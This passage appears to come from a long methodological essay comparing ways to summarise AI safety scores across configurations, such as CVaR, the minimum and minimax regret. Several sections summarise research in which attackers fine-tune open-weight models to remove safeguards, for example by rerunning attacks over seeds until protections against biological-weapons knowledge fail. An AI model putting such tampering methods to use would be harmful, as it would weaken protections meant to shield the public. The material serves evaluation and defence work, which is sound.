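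Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call anything a risk measure unless it is coherent. This is probably too strict for safety scores. Subadditivity matters to a developer adding up the risks of several systems, but much less to someone choosing between two methods for a single system. Rockafellar also notes that some researchers reject positive homogeneity, and there is good reason to doubt it for safety, since twice as many unsafe answers may do more than twice as much harm. A stronger reason to prefer CVaR seems to be that a quantile doesn't change when the results beyond it get worse.

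### CVaR as a mean with the wrong weights

CVaR has a second interpretation that makes the tail fraction easier to choose. Suppose that a developer has estimated the exposure weights w₁, …, wₙ but suspects that they are wrong. The true weights v₁, …, vₙ could be anything that adds up to 1, as long as no configuration's true weight is more than 1/α times its estimate. CVaR is the lowest mean that is possible under this limit:

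CVaR = the minimum of v₁s₁ + … + vₙsₙ, where each vᵢ is between 0 and wᵢ/α

This minimum comes from giving the worst configuration as much weight as the limit allows, then the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to 1. In the earlier example, 4% of use fell on a configuration scoring 0.40, 10% on one scoring 0.70 and 86% on one scoring 0.98. At α = 10%, a configuration's weight can be up to ten times its share of use, so the worst gets 40% and the next worst gets the remaining 60%. The mean is then 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.58, the same as before.

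*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) uses this interpretation for AI systems that plan under uncertainty, where the probability of any outcome can rise by a factor of at most 1/α. At α = 100%, no weight can rise, so CVaR equals the mean. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) explains that CVaR approaches the worst case as α approaches zero. CVaR therefore ranges from the mean to the minimum, and a developer who distrusts the weights more would choose a smaller α.

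Measurements of real use can help to choose α. The forecasts for ChatGPT suggested that changes in what users asked could cause errors of up to about a factor of 2.5, which corresponds to α = 40%. The Claude routing bug raised the share of misrouted requests from 0.8% to 16%, a twentyfold increase, which corresponds to α = 5%. The table shows how the choice of α affects the comparison between Methods A and B.

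| Tail fraction | Largest rise in any weight | A has the higher CVaR if its failing settings have an estimated share below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 11.9% |
| 40% | 2.5 times | 4.7% |
| 10% | 10 times | 1.2% |
| 5% | 20 times | 0.6% |

A developer who estimates the share at 3% should choose A if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2.5, and B if it could be wrong by a factor of 10.

The limit on the weights can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. It allows every bad configuration to gain weight at once, which is unlikely if the configurations fail for unrelated reasons. But a configuration with an estimated weight of zero keeps that weight however bad it is, because the limit only lets weights grow by a fixed factor. If attackers discover a setting that nobody used before, CVaR with the old weights gives no protection against it.

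### CVaR across repeated runs

Researchers have used CVaR across runs to measure the reliability of learning algorithms. Their data are about task performance, not safety, but the data still show whether the tail contains information missing from a typical score.

Chan and colleagues proposed a set of reliability metrics for reinforcement learning, including the CVaR of final performance across training runs. The runs can differ in their seeds, settings or implementation details, depending on what the researcher wants to study. Other metrics measure spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, or apply CVaR to sudden drops in performance during a single run.

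They tested five algorithms on simulated robot-control tasks, with 30 runs per algorithm and task, and four variants of DQN on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. They tuned selected settings for each robot task before fixing them, and also kept the Atari settings fixed. The experiments therefore measured variation between seeds, although the same metric can measure variation between configurations.

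The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. In the robot tasks, SAC and TD3 had the best medians of the five algorithms during training. Their medians were similar, but SAC did better than TD3 on every reliability metric for that stage, including CVaR across runs. In the Atari games, Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability metrics. Some of those differences were not statistically significant.

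The Atari results provide little evidence about rare failures, because each game had only five runs. Hugging Face's *rl reliability*, a packaged version of the metrics, uses a 5% tail by default. With five runs, that tail contains only the worst run, so CVaR equals the minimum.

*tidyHEBO* (Zhukov, Shaburova and Antonets, 2026) used CVaR to compare optimisers, programs that search for good settings with a limited number of trials. Each optimiser ran 30 times per task, and its CVaR was the average of the worst tenth of the results, about three runs. Across 19 tasks from Olympus, a collection of simulated scientific experiments, the paper's own optimiser had an average rank of 1.53 out of five by the median and 1.21 by CVaR. It used the same default configuration on every task, so the differences between its runs on a given task came from chance.

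Their results on Ackley, a test function with many misleading local optima, show why the median and the spread are not enough. The numbers measure how far a run was from the best possible result over 100 trials, so lower is better.

| Optimiser | Median | CVaR, worst tenth | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| tidyHEBO | 25.5 | 74.0 | 17.9 |
| LogEI | 57.5 | 88.1 | 29.1 |
| Optuna | 75.3 | 85.6 | 6.5 |
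| HEBO | 78.7 | 90.6 | 38.4 |
| Random search | 85.2 | 91.1 | 5.2 |

Random search has the smallest spread because it is consistently bad. LogEI has a much better median than Optuna but a slightly worse CVaR. Even tidyHEBO, the best optimiser by both measures, is nearly three times as far from the ideal in its worst runs as in a typical run. A safety method with a similar pattern would look good in most tests but occasionally perform almost as badly as no method at all.

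### Objections to CVaR

The choice of tail fraction α can seem arbitrary. Rockafellar and Uryasev list 10%, 5% and 1% as the common choices in finance, and nothing about AI systems makes these numbers special. But the mean and the minimum are CVaR at the two ends of the scale, so using either one also means choosing α, even if the choice is never discussed.

The choice of α may also matter less than it seems. With the original 20 equally weighted configurations, Method B has the highest CVaR of the three methods at every tail fraction below about 84%, so a developer looking for the best method would need to know only that α is well below that. The order of the other two depends more on α. A has a higher CVaR than C below about 8.5%, a lower one from there to 52.5%, and a higher one again above that. When a ranking depends on α, the developer should report CVaR at several tail fractions. Rockafellar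 also shows that a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels is coherent, though the developer would then have to choose several arbitrary numbers instead of one.

Another objection is that CVaR needs a score whose differences are meaningful. A quantile depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or compressing the scale never changes which method has the better quantile, but it can change which has the better CVaR. At α = 10%, Method C has a CVaR of 0.485 and Method A has 0.40. Replacing each score with its square root keeps the scores in the same order, but A then has the higher CVaR, at 0.63 to C's 0.49.

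For safety scores as defined here, the original scale has a clear meaning, because a drop of 0.1 always represents one more request in ten handled unsafely. The mean also relies on equal differences in score having the same meaning. The objection is much stronger when a human or a language model grades answers from 1 to 5, since the step from 1 to 2 may matter far more than the step from 4 to 5. A quantile is safer for such grades. Chan and colleagues faced a related problem because rewards in different tasks have different scales, so they ranked the algorithms within each task and averaged the ranks. This makes tasks comparable but discards the size of the differences, the information that makes CVaR more useful than a quantile.

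The most serious practical objection is that tail estimates are noisy. With 20 configurations and α = 10%, CVaR depends on only the two worst scores, and a small sample may miss the bad configurations altogether. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, DQN agents learn to cross a simulated area with puddles, and about 5% of them perform very badly. A sample of ten agents has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) of including none of these, in which case its CVaR looks excellent.

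CVaR generally needs more configurations than the mean for the same precision, but a small sample can make the mean unreliable too. In that example, when Patterson and colleagues drew ten good agents and missed the tail, the average was far too high, and four of the confidence intervals they tried did not contain the true mean. They needed about 20 runs to show the variation accurately and 30 to estimate the mean.

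Measurement error can also make CVaR look too low. Suppose Method B's true score is 0.92 in all 20 configurations and the developer tests each one on a different set of 500 prompts. The two lowest measured scores will average about 0.90, because choosing the lowest scores selects configurations that scored below their true value by chance. Retesting the lowest-scoring configurations on new prompts, and using only the new results for them, would remove most of this error. Retesting would not reveal bad configurations that the developer never sampled.

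### The interquartile mean

Many reinforcement learning researchers remove noisy tails from their results. Agarwal and Castro (2021), in *RLiable*, recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest 25% and the highest 25% of scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary mean and uses more of the data than the median. Its confidence intervals are also narrower, so researchers need fewer runs to show an improvement. This matters when five runs on 50 Atari games can take more than 1,000 days on a single GPU. The measure is still used, for example in *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which reports interquartile means across seeds.

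The interquartile mean removes the configurations that matter most for a safety claim. It gives Method A a score of 0.99, Method C 0.97 and Method B 0.92, so Method B ranks last even though it is the only method without a failing configuration. Method A could score 0 in five of its 20 configurations and still get 0.99.

Patterson and colleagues criticise the interquartile mean even for task performance. They saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in almost every environment they tested. In a simulated moon landing, some agents flew away and never returned, and in another task, a few agents learned to jump off a cliff immediately every time. Discarding these agents, as the interquartile mean does, makes the results tidier but ignores a real weakness of the algorithm. Rat researchers sometimes exclude animals that perform badly, but they can point to known genes that cause poor performance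 on particular tasks. There is no comparable knowledge to justify excluding a failed agent.

The interquartile mean is more useful for combining results from different tasks, as its designers intended. Some Atari games are so easy that almost every algorithm does well, and others are nearly impossible, so neither kind helps much in comparing algorithms. A safety researcher might have a similar reason to leave out test sets that every model passes. That reason doesn't apply to test sets that only some configurations fail.

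Agarwal and Castro also propose the optimality gap, which keeps the low scores. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, with scores above the target counting as zero shortfall. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula uses the same kind of shortfall, but here the researcher chooses the target instead of the tail fraction. With a target of 0.90, the gap is 0 for Method B, 0.045 for Method C and 0.05 for Method A. A developer with a clear minimum standard may find a target easier to defend than a value of α.

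## The case for the minimum

The strictest target requires every configuration to reach a given score. A method meets this target exactly when its minimum score does, so checking it requires neither exposure weights nor a tail fraction. Such a target makes sense if someone who wants to do harm can choose the configuration, or if a single failure would be intolerable, however rare.

### When an attacker picks the setting

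Harsanyi's objection to maximin is most convincing when people reach bad settings by chance. But Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that an attacker who controls the route to a failure can trigger it every time, even if it would happen by accident only one time in a million.

An attacker with a free choice of settings puts all the exposure weight on the worst one. The minimum is therefore the lowest mean that any set of weights can produce:

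minimum = the smallest possible value of v₁s₁ + … + vₙsₙ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

CVaR solves the same problem with a limit on how far each weight can rise, but attackers don't respect that limit.

Real traffic includes both attackers and people who keep the default settings. Suppose attackers always use the settings where Method A fails, and 1% of everyone else's harmful requests use those settings by chance. Method A then has a higher mean than Method B only if attackers send less than about 11% of all harmful requests. As the attackers' share approaches 100%, Method A's mean approaches its minimum of 0.40.

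The argument for the minimum applies only to settings that attackers can control. A customer of a hosted model may control the temperature but not the learning rate, whereas someone who downloads the weights can retrain the model and choose both.

Qi and colleagues connect the choice between averages and worst cases to two engineering traditions. Safety engineers mostly deal with accidents, whose causes stay fairly stable, so past failures are a good guide to future ones. Security engineers face opponents who change their methods and can target a system's weakest point. They therefore treat defence as a minimax game, in which the defender tries to minimise the largest loss an attacker can cause. Neither tradition is enough by itself. A filter that a determined attacker can bypass may still prevent many accidents, but a developer who looked only at the worst case might discard it.

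The argument from intolerable failure applies even without an attacker. If a developer has promised every hospital a score of at least 0.90, good results elsewhere don't help the hospital with the worst configuration. For catastrophic harm, though, the argument rules out too much. Method B mishandles 8% of harmful requests in every configuration, so someone who makes 20 independent attempts has an 81% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. If a single unsafe answer is intolerable, B is unacceptable too. If it is only very harmful, a defender of the mean can multiply the harm by its probability, and the lowest score is no longer decisive.

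### Average-case safety and worst-case security

Open-weight models are the clearest case of attackers choosing the settings, because anyone can download and modify them. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) distinguishes between average-case safety and worst-case security for these models. Average-case safety concerns ordinary users, who might accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it for an innocent purpose. Worst-case security concerns whether any attacker can deliberately remove the safeguards. Most stakeholders want both but care more about security, because a single successful attacker could do critical harm.

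The paper re-examined RepNoise and TAR, two safeguards designed to survive later training by an attacker. The researchers tested each safeguard only against the kinds of attack it was supposed to withstand. They first repeated attacks from the original evaluations five times each, with different random seeds. The originally reported results fell within the range of the five reruns, so the earlier figures were accurate. But the worst rerun often left little of the protection.

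TAR was meant to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the protected model scored about 25%, no better than guessing. In the original evaluation, two of the three attacks that Qi and colleagues reran had failed completely, and the other had raised the score to about 45%. In the reruns, the most successful of five attempts at each attack raised it above 60%, close to the score of the model without TAR. For RepNoise, the most harmful of the five results almost matched that of the unprotected model in some tests. The original code had no randomness, so each test had produced only one result.

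An attacker with a copy of the model can repeat an attack and keep the best result, which effectively means choosing the seed. If one attempt in five succeeds, the attacker needs five attempts on average, which is somewhat more work but doesn't prevent the attack.

Qi and colleagues also criticise the original evaluation for reporting TAR's mean result over 28 attack configurations, 20 of which were variations on the same approach. Two of the 28 used a technique that largely defeated the safeguard, as TAR's own designers had found, but those two had only 7% of the weight in the mean. If they had the two lowest scores, a 10% quantile would be the third-lowest score and would miss both. CVaR would include both, and the minimum would be the lower of the two.

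Repetition also doesn't affect the minimum. Adding 20 more versions of an attack that fails would raise the mean without making the model any safer, but it wouldn't change the minimum.

### Declared limits

A worst-case claim needs limits, because somebody with enough money could always train a new model without safeguards. Qi and colleagues give the example of safes, where a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover explosives or longer attacks. They ask developers of AI safeguards to state the limits of their claims just as clearly, and ask evaluators to repeat experiments with different seeds and design attacks for the particular safeguard.

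Later evaluators have put much of this into practice. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against a declared set of nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, an automated search had 40 trials to find the most harmful result. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the search could choose a model that could no longer help anyone. When the search considered only harmfulness, one model's accuracy on that test fell from 59% to 18%.

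Hossain and colleagues report a worst result above 0.74 for every model, on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. They also report averages, which can show an improvement that the worst case hides. A safeguard called CRL lowered average harmfulness after innocent retraining from 0.35 to 0.26, but it hardly changed the worst result over all attacks, which was 0.88 without CRL and 0.87 with it.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that the final result of an attack is not enough to judge a safeguard. A model that stays safe for 400 training steps before its safeguards collapse is much harder to attack than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally unsafe. They measure safety and general capability at regular intervals, multiply the two and calculate the area under the resulting curve, which is essentially an average over the course of the attack. A defender of the minimum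 could instead fix the attacker's budget, as the safe rating does, and take the lowest score within it. With a budget of 200 steps, only the first model would pass.

A safety score needs a capability requirement beside it, because a model that never gives a coherent answer could have a perfect minimum. TAR's results in both evaluations show this need. In Dahlgren and Muhamed's ranking, TAR came last of 11 models because its general capability collapsed, although it kept most of the hazardous knowledge hidden. In TamperBench, it reduced the worst result by 0.12, but the protected model scored only about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the original.

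### The worst runs of AI agents

The minimum can also change a ranking when no attacker is involved. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models working as agents. Its data measure task reliability, not safety. Each agent had to download records from a simulated trade database, handle errors and duplicate rows, and submit a clean set. The score was F1, which fell if an agent submitted wrong records or omitted correct ones. Each model attempted five tasks with ten seeds per task, for 50 runs.

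In the table, CVaR is the average of each model's ten worst runs.

| Model | Mean | CVaR, worst fifth | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.974 | 0.869 | 0.824 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.943 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.720 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.799 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.320 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.610 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
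| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o had the fifth-highest mean, 0.805, but scored 0.00 in its worst run. Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787. The minimum also separates Haiku from GPT-5, which had a slightly higher mean but scored 0.00 in its worst run.

GPT-4o's zeros reflect a recurring weakness. All six came from a task that involved removing duplicate records. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on this task 30 times, and it always began by asking for page 0, although the numbering started at 1. In 14 runs, it eventually tried another page and completed the task perfectly. In the other 16, it repeated the same request several times, gave up and submitted no records.

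GPT-5's minimum rests on much weaker evidence, because only one of its 50 runs scored zero. If the runs are independent, that result is compatible with a failure rate from below 0.1% to about 10%. Both models have the same minimum, even though GPT-5 failed only once and the other model failed its worst task more often than not.

### What the lowest score ignores

Five of the eight models have a minimum of 0.00. GPT-5, which almost always did well, ties with Qwen2.5 7B, which failed every run. A developer can also improve 19 of 20 configurations without raising the minimum.

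A rule called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. It would put GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4o, since GPT-5's second-lowest score is 0.80 and GPT-4o's is zero. But leximin helps only with exact ties, so a model that scored 0.01 in every run would still rank above GPT-5.

Ignoring the other scores is reasonable if attackers already know the worst setting. If they have to search for it, the number of bad settings affects how long the search takes. This is one reason Hossain and colleagues report an average over malicious attacks alongside the worst case.

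A single absurd setting can also determine the minimum. Zhang and colleagues ran a sixth task in which the agents had to submit 750 records, far more than their output limits allowed. Even a perfect agent could have scored at most 0.26 or 0.46, depending on the limit. Including this task would have lowered Haiku's minimum from 0.787 to 0.00 and Fable 5's from 0.824 to 0.011. The researchers left it out of the main comparison and published its scores separately.

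That exclusion seems fair, but a developer could invent a similar excuse for any embarrassing failure. This would be harder if the developer declared the reference set and the grounds for exclusion before testing. A requirement that the model remain useful, like the one in TamperBench, also excludes many absurd settings without anyone judging them one by one.

A developer can even get a higher minimum by testing less. The observed minimum is the lowest score among the configurations tried, so adding tests can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If a developer tests five of Method A's 20 configurations at random, there is a 55% chance of missing both failing ones and reporting a minimum of 0.99. A developer who tests all 20 will report 0.40, which makes the same method look much less safe.

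A fixed number of tests, chosen by someone other than the developer, removes this incentive. It makes methods comparable, but the true minimum could still be lower than the observed one. Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the original attack settings could defeat TAR more reliably. A tolerance bound allows for untested settings, but it lets a small share of them have any score, and attackers look for those settings. The evidence supports a narrower claim, such as "no attack in this declared set lowered the score below 0.80 in 40 trials".

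Finally, measurement error can make the minimum too low, and CVaR too, so the worst setting needs to be rerun several times, as was done to confirm GPT-4o's failures. How to summarise the repeats depends on who controls the seed. The average of the new runs is appropriate for ordinary users of a hosted system, but if an attacker can keep trying, the worst confirmed run matters, provided the low score reflects a real failure of the safeguard.

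### Minimax regret

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the minimax rule, called maximin when higher scores are better, for decisions where nobody can defend a particular set of probabilities. His colleague Leonard Savage called it "ultrapessimistic", according to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), and proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951. Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases.

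Regret compares a method with the best one available in the same setting:

regret = best score of any available method in that setting − the method's own score

Minimax regret means choosing the method whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a developer is choosing between two new methods, D and E, and doesn't know whether customers will use an ordinary setting or a very difficult one.

| Method | Score in difficult setting | Score in ordinary setting | Minimum | Largest regret, D and E only | Largest regret, with F |
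|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| F | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | not included | 0.88 |

With only D and E available, D ranks first by the minimum because it does slightly better in the difficult setting, but E ranks first by minimax regret. E scores at most 0.02 below the better method in any setting, while D can score 0.28 below. The difficult setting has little influence on regret because both methods do badly there, which answers much of the objection that one absurd setting can decide the result.

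Maximin and minimax regret can disagree. In an example from *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), the option that maximin ranks first of four comes last under minimax regret. For methods A and B, both rules prefer B, because A scores 0.52 less than B in the settings where A fails, and B scores only 0.07 less than A elsewhere.

Manski applies the rules to medical treatments whose average results are known only within a range, and the same reasoning works for safety methods. Suppose one method's score in a new product could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.99 and another's from 0.65 to 0.70. The second method is the maximin choice because its lowest possible score is higher. The first is the minimax regret choice because it can fall short of the second by at most 0.10, while the second can fall short of the first by as much as 0.34.

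Adding an irrelevant option can change which method minimax regret selects, a well-known weakness that *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) examines. Method F does well in the difficult setting and terribly in the ordinary one, so neither rule would select it. But its score of 0.70 becomes the best in the difficult setting, which changes E's largest regret to 0.42 and D's to 0.40, so minimax regret now selects D. A company could exploit this by adding a useless method to a comparison. *Econometrics For Decision Making* concludes that this isn't a sound reason to reject minimax regret, partly because the rule never selects a dominated option when it has a single solution. An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every setting and better in at least one.

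*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) explains that a small maximum regret means a method is close to the best available one in every setting. This is useful to a developer who has to choose a method, but it cannot show that the choice is safe. If every available method scores 0.30 in some setting, they all have zero regret there, and an attacker who finds that setting will get unsafe answers to 70% of harmful requests whichever method the developer chose.

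## The case against a single summary

Some researchers object to reducing the scores to one figure at all. They want developers to publish the score of every configuration, or to certify only the one they will ship. A customer who runs one configuration has little use for an average over 20. If a developer ships one of Method A's 18 good configurations, users get a configuration that scores 0.99, even though A's mean is 0.931 and its minimum is 0.40.

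### Changes that cancel out

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six language models in four configurations: direct calls and three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, one copy of the model answers, a second criticises the answer, and the first can then revise it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the task into parts, answers each separately and combines the results.

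Each model answered the same questions in every configuration. The questions came from four benchmarks: BBQ, which tests for social bias; TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions; a set of questions about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's opinions; and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that look harmful. The analysis covers 60,112 answers.

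In the table, the range is the gap between a model's best and worst configuration on one benchmark, in percentage points.

| Model | Average range | Largest range | Safe answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.7 | 47.5 | 66.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 17.3 | 25.6 | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.2 | 24.7 | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | 23.9 | 70.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 19.0 | 68.8% |
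| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.1 | 12.8 | 89.2% |

Gemini's figures cover only three benchmarks, and some of each range is noise.

An average can hide large changes in individual models and benchmarks. With map-reduce, Opus resisted sycophancy in 32.2% of its answers, down from 49.0% with direct calls, while Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over the five models with valid sycophancy data rose by 0.4 points. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the pooled score over all benchmarks by only 0.8 points, because a rise of 4.1 points on TruthfulQA partly offset a fall of about 7.6 points on BBQ.

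Part of the map-reduce effect comes from the test itself. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when the model splits up a question, the parts it answers separately rarely include the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. A score can therefore change because a configuration breaks the test, which is a reason to look at individual results before summarising them.

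The scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Even such a small share can include an important drop in safety, because the calculation compares the variance between scaffold averages with the variance of single answers, each of which is either safe or unsafe. The average safety rates were 75.9% with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The 7.3-point drop from direct calls to map-reduce means about one more unsafe answer in every 14, but the variance of the four rates is only about 0.0009, compared with about 0.19 for a single answer.

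### The reliability of a composite index

Gringras also asked whether one safety index, averaged over all scaffolds and benchmarks, would reliably distinguish between models. The generalizability coefficient, G, estimates how much of the variation in the models' averages would persist if someone had chosen different scaffolds and benchmarks. For four of each, the standard formula is:

G = V(model) / [ V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/4 + V(model × benchmark)/4 + V(rest)/16 ]

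V(model) is the variance of the models' true averages over every scaffold and benchmark that could have been chosen. The next two terms measure how much the differences between models change from one scaffold or benchmark to another, and the last covers everything else. If G is 1, the index would rank the models the same way whichever scaffolds and benchmarks were chosen. If G is 0, the differences between the models' observed averages come entirely from that choice.

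The estimated G was 0.251. V(model), the variance between the models' true averages, was about 0.00069, which is a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Dividing that variance by G gives a standard deviation of about 5.2 points for the measured averages, so a five-point lead on the index could easily come from the choice of tests. Most of the instability arose because different models did well on different benchmarks. Even with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, the predicted G is only 0.51.

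These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on five models. The 95% interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the index could be worthless or quite reliable. About 18% of the resampled datasets gave a value above 0.70, a conventional minimum for acceptable reliability. Gringras concludes that such an index should not decide whether a company releases a model. This seems right, because whoever relies on the index should have to show it is reliable. But the interval doesn't show that every possible index is unreliable.

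*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post by the same author, made the stronger claim that separate reporting was "a mathematical necessity". In that analysis, the scaffold explained 0.4% of the variance and the benchmark 19.3%, and G was 0.000, with an interval from 0 to 0.752. The claim did not follow even from those results, because G could have been as high as 0.752. The revised analysis excluded faulty records, including 2,000 sycophancy answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro that the post had attributed to Gemini 3 Pro.

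G is also only indirect evidence about summaries across configurations. It measures the reliability of an index that combines benchmarks as well as scaffolds, and most of the unreliability comes from the benchmarks. A developer could avoid combining them by calculating a separate CVaR across configurations for each benchmark. But G covers only the differences between models. A claim that a model gives safe answers at least 90% of the time is about its absolute level, which also depends on how hard the chosen benchmarks are, so the reliability of such a claim can't be higher than G.

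### Reporting each task separately

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, makes a similar recommendation for systems that learn from reward. Castro helped develop the interquartile mean, but now advises researchers to rely less on aggregate performance and analyse each game separately. In one example, the ranking of two algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, by interquartile mean can change dramatically depending on which Atari games are included. The best settings for an algorithm also vary from game to game.

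The example measures task performance, not safety. Castro also wants research to explain why algorithms succeed or fail, and a researcher with that aim can publish all the results without ranking the methods, but a developer who has to choose a method this week has to rank them.

### Certifying the chosen configuration

Certification lets the developer decide without averaging over configurations that nobody will use. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed Redline, a procedure for choosing faster settings for a language model while limiting the damage to its answers. They tested it mainly on block-diffusion models, which write text in blocks and can fill in several words at once. One setting is the confidence threshold for accepting a word, and lowering it usually makes the model faster.

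Redline compares each candidate configuration with a reference, usually the default settings:

risk = probability that the reference answers a prompt correctly and the candidate does not

The operator sets a risk budget b, such as 10%, and a failure probability δ, which is 10% throughout the paper. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run all m configurations, including the reference, on the same n prompts.
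2. For each configuration, count the prompts that the reference gets right and the configuration gets wrong. Calculate the probability of a count this low or lower if the true risk were exactly b. This is the p-value.
3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be at most δ/m, the next at most δ/(m − 1), and so on. Stop at the first one that is too large. This is Holm's correction for multiple tests.
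4. Deploy the fastest configuration that passed.

The correction is needed because every extra test is another chance for a bad configuration to pass by luck. If eight bad configurations each had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one did would be 57%. With the correction, there is at least a 90% chance that every passing configuration is within the budget, so the operator can choose the fastest of them without weakening the guarantee.

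Lee and colleagues tested eight configurations for a model called SDAR on 1,012 mathematics problems. A configuration with a true risk of 10% would lose about 101 correct answers on average. One candidate lost 72 and passed, because its p-value of 0.0009 was below its limit of 0.0167. The next lost 84, or 8.3%, and failed because its p-value of 0.037 was above its limit of 0.02. Redline therefore chose the first, which produced 13.1% more text per step of computation than the default. It lost 7.1% of answers, but its accuracy was only 2.5 points lower because it also solved some problems that the default got wrong.

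Lee and colleagues compared Redline with the common rule of choosing the fastest configuration whose mean accuracy is within a fixed tolerance of the reference. They split the problems in half at random 1,000 times, chose a configuration on one half and measured its risk on the other. With SDAR and a risk budget of 10%, Redline's choice exceeded the budget in 3.4% of splits, compared with more than 70% for the mean-accuracy rule at every tolerance of five points or more. On another model, LLaDA2, smaller tolerances led to slower configurations than Redline chose. The two rules made the same choice where every faster configuration was well within the budget.

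Redline without its correction for multiple tests exceeded the budget in 17.5% of splits, so the correction explains some of the difference, but most of the difference comes from what each rule counts. When Lee and colleagues applied an equally careful test to the net fall in accuracy, the fall stayed within 10% in every split. But measured on all the problems, the configurations chosen this way exceeded the budget for lost answers in 91.4% of splits, and Redline's exceeded it in none. This is evidence against letting new successes cancel new failures. Redline's risk is also an average over prompts, so a defender of the mean could accept this evidence and average the lost answers instead.

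These results concern the quality of answers in mathematics and programming, not safety. A safety version could count the harmful requests that the reference handles safely and the candidate doesn't. But like regret, this count leaves out failures the two share.

Counting every unsafe answer would fix this, but a strict budget requires many prompts. With a budget of 1% and eight configurations, even a configuration that gave no unsafe answers would need 437 prompts to meet the strictest of Holm's limits. Many common safety test sets are smaller than that.

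### Settings that change after certification

A certificate covers only the configurations that passed, but customers may use others. Redline handles part of this problem well because its guarantee covers all the passing configurations at once, so an operator can switch between them without a new test. Lee and colleagues say that operators must recalibrate if the kinds of prompts change or if the system batches requests differently.

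A configuration that nobody tested has no guarantee, even if it looks more cautious than a certified one. In the SDAR experiment, one configuration demanded more confidence before accepting a word but relaxed another threshold. It was slower than the default, and on 8.4% of all problems it gave a wrong answer where the default gave a right one. Changing the scaffold can have much larger unexpected effects. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA scores spanned 47.5 points across scaffolds, so a customer who uses map-reduce could infer very little from a certificate for direct calls.

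A company that hosts its own model can lock the settings or require a new test before changing them, but it can't do either once customers have downloaded the model's weights. Limiting the certificate to certain settings doesn't make the others safer. If the developer certifies one of Method A's good configurations and some customers then switch to the failing ones, A's mean stays above Method B's only while the failing configurations account for less than 11.9% of use. To check this, the developer still needs the exposure weights, which certification seemed to make unnecessary.

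### Summaries that return unstated

Gringras proposes a scorecard that gives a safety rate for each combination of benchmark and configuration, and deliberately leaves out a composite index. Unlike an average, the scorecard lets a hospital that uses only one scaffold read the column for that scaffold and ignore the rest.

Each entry is still a summary. With map-reduce, the combined score on XSTest and OR-Bench rose by about 8 points on average, largely because some models refused fewer harmless requests. But Llama 4 also refused fewer unsafe requests (83.2% instead of 94.4%). An entry can also combine results from different technical set-ups. One of the three services that supplied Gemini's answers returned unreadable responses to 3.0% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.6% for the other two, and unreadable answers counted as unsafe.

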